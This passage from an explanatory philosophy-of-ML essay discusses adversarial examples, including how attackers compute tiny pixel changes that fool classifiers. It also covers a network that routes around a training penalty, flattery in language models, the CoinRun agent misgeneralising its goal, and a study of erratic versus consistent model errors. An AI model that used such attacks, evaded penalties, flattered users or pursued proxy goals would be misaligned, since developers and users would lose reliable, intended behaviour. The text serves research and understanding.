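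Training can produce something that looks more like persistence. In an experiment with pictures of birds, Fel and colleagues identified a direction in a network's internal activity that encoded the background, and penalised the network for relying on it. As training continued, the network began to encode the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover. They call this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and training had only reduced the loss in a way the penalty still allowed.

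The best argument for a shared vocabulary is that failures with and without motives may have a common cause. Fel and colleagues call this cause underspecification, meaning that the training objective doesn't settle how a model should do the task, so a model can succeed in ways nobody wanted. They count misalignment and shortcut learning as two of its forms, and they use similar penalties to discourage reliance on chest drains in X-ray classifiers and flattery in language models. This supports studying the two together, but not calling both misalignment. "Underspecified" is also the more practical diagnosis, since an engineer can learn from it that something is missing from the objective and has to be added.

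Broad misalignment does cover one kind of failure that "relies on the wrong cue" leaves out. The Mount Sinai labels recorded whether a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, but a diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms. A network could examine only the lungs, reproduce those labels perfectly, and still diagnose pneumonia in many people who don't have it. It would use the right cues, but its developers would have trained it to predict what radiologists write. Both "misaligned" and "malfunctioning" fit that case, but describing the network as "trained on the wrong labels" would help developers fix it sooner.

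## An image classifier fooled by tiny changes: whether learned parts have functions

A radiologist could have pointed out the metal token that revealed the hospital, but image classifiers also rely on patterns that people cannot see. Someone who alters those patterns can change a classifier's answer without visibly changing the picture. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. In a well-known case, a network that recognised a photograph of a panda labelled it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice.

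An attacker can find such a change with much the same calculation that trains the network, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how the loss would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, then brightens or darkens every pixel a little, whichever makes the wrong answer more likely.

Tiny changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to between 0 and 1. If a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1, then changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.07. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like a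 weighted sum when the changes are very small.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a network that correctly classified 94.1 per cent of ordinary test pictures. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the network correctly classified 0.7 per cent.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers exploit patterns that predict the label in new pictures as well as in the training data. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flukes caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

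A feature here is any number that one can calculate from a picture, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and scale the feature f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if y × f is above zero on average, so that f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to every picture.

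For example, a measure of ear shape might have an average of 0.8, and an attacker might be able to shift it by only 0.1, so its worst-case average is 0.7 and it is robust. A faint texture might have an average of 0.2, and an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.5. The texture is useful in ordinary pictures, but its worst-case average is −0.3, so under attack it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two, because relying on either lowers the loss.

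To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog might look the same but now have the label "ship". They then trained a second network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

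A person who tried to learn the ten classes from these labels would end up guessing, and guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. The second network was right 63.3 per cent of the time. In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might become a "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the actual score was 43.7 per cent. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got somewhat lower figures:

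| Labels in training | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Wrong, fixed for each class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The result also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five kinds of scan and slide. A network trained only on invisible patterns correctly identified whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia 81.62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

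### How much the result explains

*Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reviews the dispute that followed. Sceptics largely reproduced the results, but some disputed the interpretation. Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network might simply have acquired what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have passed between the networks, because the changes altered nothing visible. This is nearly right, but Gabriel Goh found that a small amount of information about robust features also gets through when the labels are random. The version with fixed labels is therefore the better evidence, because the visible shapes in its images count against the right answer.

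Preetum Nakkiran raised a more lasting objection by constructing adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that such cases exist. To find out how common they are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. An attack that exploits a pattern in the data should also affect these networks, because they will have learned similar patterns, while one that exploits a peculiarity of one network's weights should have little effect on the others. When colour values could change by 3 steps, about 40 per cent of successful attacks moved the other networks' answers less than a tenth as far as a real change of subject would. At 8 steps the share was 0.2 per cent. Crawford and colleagues call the attacks that don't carry over "adversarial bugs", and think there is probably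 a continuum between these and attacks that exploit patterns in the data.

There is also no widely accepted explanation for why networks are so sensitive, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025). Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposes one based on research into networks' internal workings. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps do little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.2, each adds only 0.02 to the network's evidence for a cat, but together they add 1.

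In very small networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made attacks more effective, and that adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures with their correct labels, reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. This is good evidence that overlap contributes to the problem, but not that it is the main cause. The overlap explanation also fits the wrong-label experiment, since the attacker's changes would contain traces of features that are useful elsewhere.

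Invisible patterns can also mislead a classifier when nobody is attacking it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 of them. When the researchers filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8 per cent of those 2,140 correctly. Invisible patterns can't be blamed for all 2,140 errors, because any two classifiers will disagree about some pictures. Only the ordinary network was right on another 5,002 photographs, so its sensitivity to fine detail probably helped on balance.

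### In what sense it is not a bug

The title of the 2019 paper plays on the programmers' joke that a fault is "not a bug but a feature". It means that these patterns are not accidents of one training run. But a classifier can rely on patterns that do predict the label and still fail at what people use it for.

On Baker's definition, whether a fooled classifier has malfunctioned depends on who is using it and where. Researchers have shown that a few well-placed stickers can make a vision system read a stop sign as a yield sign. If a driverless car drives past such a sign without stopping, it has malfunctioned, because its owner is a competent operator using it on a public road, where stickers on signs are common. A program that sorts holiday photos has not malfunctioned when somebody doctors a photo to fool it, because it is then outside its intended conditions. In both cases the network is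 responding to patterns that usually predict the right answer.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decided which pictures count as nearly the same. For a classifier, a cat's ears are no more natural a clue than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. This agrees with theories of function, on which the standard for a vending machine's error also comes from outside the machine. Ilyas and colleagues also use the word "misalignment", but they mean a geometric mismatch between two ways of measuring how far apart two pictures are, which does not imply that the network is trying to do anything.

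Buckner thinks researchers have overlooked the possibility that a non-robust pattern is an artefact, by which he means a systematic by-product of processing, such as lens flare, rather than a made thing. They tend to assume that the pattern is either random noise or a real regularity in the world. Artefacts can carry information. For example, when a computer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum always overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, so it might help someone who wants to time a heartbeat. But someone who relied on it for the signal's height when calibrating a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

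Whether such a by-product is a defect therefore depends on its use, and Buckner recommends finding out how each kind of pattern arises before relying on it. Some users might accept a diagnosis based on an invisible texture. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would prefer a network they can interpret to one that is more often right.

### Roman concrete and the beliefs of engineers

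The classifier as a whole is clearly for labelling pictures, but it is harder to say whether the parts that training produced have functions. The philosopher Clint Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. The ICE theory, for example, requires anyone who ascribes a function to a thing to believe that it has the relevant capacity, and a classifier's developers usually have no such belief about any particular unit.

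A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that intentions can give a part its function indirectly. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its deployment function, even if its training rewarded only predicting text. A part's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the deployment function of the whole, even if nobody knows it does this.

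The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted their concrete to withstand the sea. On the deployment account, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. By the same reasoning, the unconnected cell in Thompson's circuit has the function of influencing its neighbours.

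The example is good evidence that a part can have a function its makers know nothing about, but it is less useful for choosing between the deployment account and its main rival, the selected-effects account. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, so a selected-effects theorist can use that history to assign the minerals the same function.

The deployment account may be too generous in what it counts as a function. For example, limescale sometimes seals a pinhole in an old kettle, which helps the kettle boil water by keeping the water in. Under the account's definition, the limescale has the function of sealing the hole. But if it flaked off and the kettle leaked, most people would say that the kettle had a hole in it, not that the limescale had malfunctioned.

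The minerals in Roman concrete are a regular result of the recipe, while the limescale plugged one hole in the kettle by luck. This is a better way to distinguish them than saying that limescale is a deposit and not part of the kettle, because some of the minerals also grew through reactions between water and rock. Learned parts that detect invisible patterns are more like the minerals in this respect. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, and that this is why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. An adversarial bug, which exists in only one set of weights, has less claim to a function than the limescale because it contributes nothing.

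The deployment account also has to explain how a part can malfunction. According to the abstract, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to what the whole is supposed to do. But the definition gives a part its function because it contributes, so a part that has stopped contributing, like the burnt-out heating element, would have no function to fail at. The word "characteristic" solves this problem only if something determines which contribution is characteristic. If someone damages one copy of a classifier, the intact copies can provide the standard. But if training never produced a part that detects pneumonia, there is no such part to call faulty, and only the whole classifier has failed.

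### Causal roles

The classic statement of the causal-role theory is Robert Cummins's paper *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins explains what a system can do by breaking its capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. For example, a factory can make kettles because one machine stamps out the bodies, another fits the elements, and a conveyor belt connects them in the right order. A part's function is the capacity that such an analysis assigns to it. Cummins thought an analysis worth giving only if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if the way they fit together is fairly complex.

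On Cummins's theory, a function is always relative to the capacity under analysis. If we are analysing how a classifier recognises cats, a part that responds to a faint texture has the function of adding evidence for "cat". If we are analysing how attackers make the classifier mistake dogs for cats, the same part has the function of helping the attack succeed. Neither analysis is more correct, and neither implies that the part is supposed to do anything. The deployment account is in effect Cummins's theory plus the claim that people's use of the system determines which capacity to analyse.

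Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, mostly gather evidence about causal roles but describe it in stronger terms. Gorton and Lewis write of "genuinely useful circuits", and call it interference when one feature spuriously activates another. "Spuriously" implies that the second feature should have stayed inactive, but no engineer specified when it should be active.

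Sometimes the evidence is too weak to establish even a causal role. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things researchers may mean when they say that an internal state represents something: it carries information, the information is useful for a task, the information is in a usable format, or the system uses it. A researcher who can read "cat" off a network's internal activity with a simple calculation has evidence for the first and third. To establish a causal role, they need evidence for the fourth, which they could get by changing the activity and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

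According to the abstract, deployment functions suit these researchers better than selection histories because they usually want to know how a part contributes to the task people use the system for now. That is often true, but they also want to predict failures, and a part can be dangerous because it does something that training rewarded but users have no use for. Such a part has no deployment function, so an investigator would have to describe it in terms of its training or its causal role.

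### A part that reads an invisible pattern

A classifier might have a part that raises the score for "cat" when it detects a faint texture more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. If an attacker added this texture to a photograph of a dog, the classifier would answer "cat".

If Hurshman is right, nobody's intentions give the part a function, so on an intention theory only the classifier as a whole can have failed. An investigator could say that the part caused the failure, but not that it is faulty. If training counts as selection, the selected-effects theory implies that the part's function is to respond to the texture, because doing so reduced the loss. The part did respond to the texture, so it is working properly in unsuitable surroundings, like Thompson's circuit under the light bulb. On Cummins's theory, an investigator can explain causally what happened but would find no fault.

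The deployment account gives two answers, depending on how we describe the part's contribution. If the part helps to label pictures by responding to the texture, it has done its job, but if it helps by carrying the information that there is a cat, it has misrepresented a dog as a cat. In ordinary pictures both descriptions are true. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. We can describe a frog's visual system as detecting flies and sometimes making mistakes, or as detecting small, dark, moving things and hardly ever making mistakes. According to the abstract, a part misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry. This claim requires a reason to choose the description that mentions the cat. The obvious reason is that users care about cats and not about textures, but that would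 apply to every part of the network, including those that only detect edges.

There may also be no single faulty part. If Gorton and Lewis are right, an attack can work by slightly activating many features that have nothing to do with cats. Each of those features could be useful for classifying other pictures, and the attack succeeds because of how they overlap. An investigator who examined the features one by one would not find a faulty one.

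If a part does read an invisible pattern, the deployment account, unlike its rivals, implies that the part can gain or lose its function without any change to the network. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely much less on invisible patterns. On clean microscope slides of tissue, the ordinary network scored 88.55 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.08 per cent. When the researchers degraded the pictures, for example by blurring them or adding noise, the average scores fell to 24.89 and 45.78 per cent respectively. These were artificial distortions of small pictures, so the gap may be different in real clinics. But a laboratory whose slides all come from one well-maintained scanner has a reason to want parts that read invisible patterns, while a clinic whose slides vary widely in quality has a reason to buy a network that relies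 on them less.

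## A game-playing agent that ignores the coin: when a failure looks like a wrong goal

A classifier that relies on the wrong pattern produces a single wrong label, but a program playing a video game makes hundreds of moves in succession, so if it has learned the wrong thing, its mistakes can look purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard example, a program that ran skilfully to the end of each level but left behind the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward.

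### The CoinRun experiment

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the pixels on the screen, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the trained program, or agent, on levels where the coin was in random places it could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

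An agent that runs through a whole level will touch some coins by accident. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

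The failure was easy to prevent. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

It is harder to describe what the original agent had learned to do instead. Its network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, with no clear difference between the two cases. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimates peaked just before the wall. An actor that moved to where the estimates were highest would have stopped there, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through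 and kept going right. The actor had therefore learned to move right, which matched neither the critic's high estimates near the wall nor the programmers' goal of reaching the coin.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than its training reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides give the example of an agent whose view of the game the researchers corrupted by changing the contrast. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward, where the agent scores well by doing something its designers dislike. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that was exactly what its designers wanted.

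The paper tests whether a system "appears to optimise" a goal by comparing two explanations of the path it takes. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing a goal, or it comes from a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 6.74 per cent.

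The researchers built those paths for the test, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent is goal-directed is therefore based on how its play looks. The result of such a test also depends on which devices one allows. In the grid world, a device could react only to the type of square in front of it. A richer rule, such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way", might explain much of the CoinRun play without reference to a goal.

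Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence that such behaviour is systematic. They trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. They scored every object for each agent, with a bigger difference in score meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in the training required this consistency. But consistent preferences don't prove that the agents had goals, since one could also rank metals by how strongly a magnet attracts them and accurately predict which metal in a new pair it would attract more.

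Many of these agents had trained on one object and then on another, and after the second stage they often still favoured features of the first object. If only recent selection gives a behaviour its function, this preference has no function, like a vestigial organ. Developers still need to account for it if they want to predict what their agent will do.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training agents to minimise their worst-case regret instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in the middle, and an agent runs past it. The agent earns 10 in each of the other 999 levels, for an average of 9.99, so correcting the mistake would barely raise the average. But its regret on the odd level is the full 10. The paper proves that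 goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training, though they did not always find the behaviour that the theory requires. The remedy also works only if developers include some levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

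### What training selected

On a selected-effects theory, the function of the agent's running and jumping depends on why training reinforced them. They led to reward, but in every rewarded run the agent reached both the coin and the end of the level, so its record of success is the same for either goal.

One could argue that training selected for getting the coin, because the game's code gives the reward for touching it. Without the coin, reaching the end of a level would have earned nothing. Philosophers often make this kind of argument by distinguishing what selection is *for* from what merely comes along with it. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, it selects for smallness and not for greenness. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga denies that this distinction solves the problem in general, and the CoinRun agent illustrates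 why. The balls' greenness did nothing to get them through the sieve, but moving right is how the agent got to the coin, so a full explanation of why training reinforced the behaviour includes both moving right and getting the coin.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things, even air-gun pellets. The visual state that triggers the frog's tongue could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and natural selection seems to support all three. *Making AI Intelligible* traces this objection to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and mentions that it is also a difficulty for applying such theories to AI.

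*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) reviews the main solutions. Karen Neander pointed out that the candidates form a chain, in which the frog detects small dark things to catch flies, and catches flies to get food. Likewise, the CoinRun agent moves right to reach the end, and reaches the end to touch the coin. The solutions differ in which link they choose.

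Ruth Millikan chooses a link near the end. She says the state's meaning depends on what the systems that use it need in order to succeed. The frog's tongue and stomach need food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. In CoinRun, this reasoning favours the coin, since the agent earns a reward only if its behaviour leads to the coin. Neander objects that success depends on too many things. A male hoverfly chasing a female leaves descendants only if she is fertile and survives to lay her eggs, but it seems absurd to say that he misperceives her if a bat is about to eat her. David Papineau tries to avoid this by counting only what the system that uses the state does without help from other systems. For the frog, he says, this is catching flying insects. Bergman replies that nothing else in the frog ensures that the insects are not poisonous, so it is unclear why the answer isn't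 "catching non-poisonous insects".

Neander places the function at the beginning of the chain. On her account, the frog detects small, dark, moving things, so it is working as it should when it snaps at a pellet. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent's function is to move right, and it did this perfectly when it ran through the wall. But it is hard to explain why the function shouldn't be placed even earlier. The frog also responds to patterns of light on its retina, and the agent to patterns of pixels, yet few people would say that the frog's eye is for detecting patterns on its own retina.

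Artiga separates two versions of the problem. One concerns different stages of a causal process, such as the light on the retina and the fly that reflected it. Millikan's approach handles this version well, because a stomach can't use patterns of light. The other concerns different properties of the same thing, such as being a fly, being small and being nutritious. Her approach leaves several candidates in this version.

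The same uncertainty about properties arises with trained agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, as if it had been looking for yellow things. But Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did. In both cases training had rewarded an object with a certain colour and shape, so the history of rewards alone can't explain why one agent followed the colour and others the shape.

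Bergman would accept the uncertainty. He compares it to vagueness, and says there may be no fact about whether the frog represents flies or food, just as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. He thinks this explains why the philosophers involved can't agree on which answer a good theory should give. Artiga thinks a theory has a defect if it gives several answers where, according to science and common sense, there should be only one.

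Bergman's view seems right about CoinRun's original training history. Biologists might hope to learn more about ancestral frogs, but the developers of a game-playing agent can inspect every level and every reward, and these fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level as descriptions of the goal. Unlike frogs, agents can be given a different history. If 2 per cent of the training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end, an agent that runs past it loses reward. That history favours reaching the coin over reaching the end, though it may still not favour coins over other round things.

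Moving the coin in a test can't replace such a history. The test shows what the agent does but not what it is for, just as a frog's snapping at pellets doesn't show that its tongue is for catching pellets. An intention theory can identify the agent's function more easily, because the designers plainly wanted it to reach the coin. On Baker's definition, the agent malfunctioned if they meant it for levels with the coin anywhere, but not if they meant it only for levels like those in training, because the test would then fall outside its intended conditions.

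### Where agency begins

Misalignment in the narrow sense requires a system that is trying to do something. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but systems trained by supervised learning (on examples with correct answers) are not.

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird tries pecking at a red pellet, likes the taste, and learns to peck at red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of it, and that state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions even though it pursues no goal. It learned to output "panda" when in a certain internal state because that state goes with pictures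 of pandas.

According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the later consequences of its outputs. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the right output for the current picture, and the output doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on the system's last move. The system therefore has to learn which moves lead to situations where it can get more reward.

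His main example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games. It estimates the value of each possible move, and after making a move it corrects the estimate in proportion to this error:

error = reward + discount × value of the best next move − old estimate

Suppose jumping over a pit gives no immediate reward, and the system estimates the value of the jump at 4 and the value of the best move after landing at 10. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the system raises its estimate for the jump. Over many such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the later rewards they make possible. The CoinRun agent used a different algorithm, but it also learned to make moves that led to a reward only later.

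Butlin concludes that an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs. The learning process must take account of how outputs affect later inputs, and it must serve to increase reward over a whole episode. A robot with a hand-written program for one maze is not an agent, because it has not learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

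If he is right, misalignment in the narrow sense begins with reinforcement learning. An X-ray classifier trained on labelled pictures has no goals that could conflict with anyone's, and neither does a language model trained only to predict text. When people use such a language model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this never happened in training, so the model could not learn to exploit it.

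A chatbot trained partly by reinforcement learning is a less clear case. If each word counts as an output, the model learns to choose words that lead to a good answer later, and it qualifies. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model is more like the player of slot machines. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of some translation programs. A system that has learned through rewards to carry out long tasks is a clearer case, because its actions change files or web pages that it then has to deal with.

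The CoinRun agent is clearly an agent by this standard, but it does not follow that it has the wrong goal. Butlin holds that a system's goals, like the functions of its parts, come from its history of selection or learning, and that an agent's actions are outputs selected for their contribution to greater reward. Only the coin gave any reward, so on this account the agent that runs past it is failing at its own goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe it as succeeding at a different one. Butlin says his account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way and not from habit. The account can therefore identify systems that might be misaligned in the narrow sense, but researchers need another way to establish what a system is trying to do before they can tell whether it is misaligned.

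One could object to Butlin's view by imagining a second network, trained by supervised learning to copy every move the CoinRun agent makes. Both networks would run past the coin in the same way, but on Butlin's view only the original would be an agent. Butlin accepts this, because the copy learned without any sensitivity to the moves' consequences. He also accepts that a system remains an agent after its developers stop training it. Distinguishing the networks by how they learned is a reasonable way to explain where their behaviour came from, but a safety engineer who has to predict what they will do next has no reason to treat them differently.

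A planning program causes a more serious problem. Suppose programmers give it a complete model of a warehouse and an objective, and it searches for the best sequence of actions. If they specify the wrong objective, it will search just as thoroughly for ways to achieve that. This looks like a textbook case of narrow misalignment, but Butlin denies that such planners are agents, because they don't learn. One could instead base agency on the reasoning a system does when it chooses an action. Butlin objects that this wouldn't distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His opponents could reply that there may be no important difference between the two once training is over.

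*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, a companion paper, holds that reinforcement learning is enough for a minimal form of agency, and that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead may act for reasons. Allowing for different forms of agency makes the view more flexible, but also makes it less clear how much agency misalignment requires. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommends calling a trained system a "policy", because "agent" assumes an answer to the question of whether the system has agency. Butlin argues for using the word "agent", so the criticism applies more to the field's habits than to him.

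### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

The CoinRun agent ran through the wall every time it got there. Language models often fail less predictably, giving a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much is erratic. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

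error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. A model that alternates between 10 and 16 has an average answer of 13, and bias and variance contribute 9 each. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these examples. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

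They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes relevant to safety. Across these tasks, errors were more erratic when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but more erratic.

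Model size had a less regular effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to copy, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance.

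From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a model can still consistently pursue a bad goal if its developers mistakenly trained it to do so.

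The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" although it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly "coherent". In replies, the researchers conceded that the term had caused confusion and that parts of the blog post were overstated. They defended the measure because they want to know what a model's remaining failures look like, however rare. The revised post describes the relation between intelligence and erratic error as "inconsistent", which is a fair summary of the results.

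RobertM also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small models that copied a search program often settled in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the program's steps, which doesn't suggest they preferred it. On Butlin's view they were not agents, since they learned by imitation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how systems with goals will fail.

The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but its explanation is disputable. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern reflects the questions rather than the models. The pattern would be just as useful for predicting when errors will be erratic, but this explanation would undermine the claim that models lose track of a task as they continue reasoning.

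### Whether erratic failures are malfunctions

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, but the first association is unreliable. A kettle with a burnt-out element leaves the water cold every time, and an X-ray classifier that relies on a metal token gives the same picture the same wrong score. Their errors are all bias, though neither has goals. A consistent failure may come from a wrong goal, a broken part or a design error, and researchers need further tests, such as moving the coin, to tell which.

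If a model gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, it is unlikely to be pursuing one stable goal that conflicts with its users' wishes, so narrow misalignment becomes a less plausible explanation. In this respect erratic failure is closer to malfunction, like the unreliable starter motor that Floridi and colleagues call dysfunctional. But every copy of a language model is equally erratic, so by their standard no single copy is dysfunctional, and a customer would have to compare the model with other models instead.

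Combining several answers from a model can also reduce erratic failures. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts will be right 78 per cent of the time and the majority of eleven 92 per cent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. A majority vote among copies of the CoinRun agent would still send it past the coin. Voting also helps little once a model has deleted a file or sent an email.

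Even so, some erratic failures may have more to do with values than with reliability. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or take everything into account and still choose badly because its values are poorly calibrated. Only the third failure would be a candidate for narrow misalignment. To separate the causes, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and, if that doesn't help, prompting it to ask for more. The post predicts that forgotten instructions will account for most of the erratic errors, but it reports no results.

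## Chatbots rewarded for goblin metaphors and for guessing

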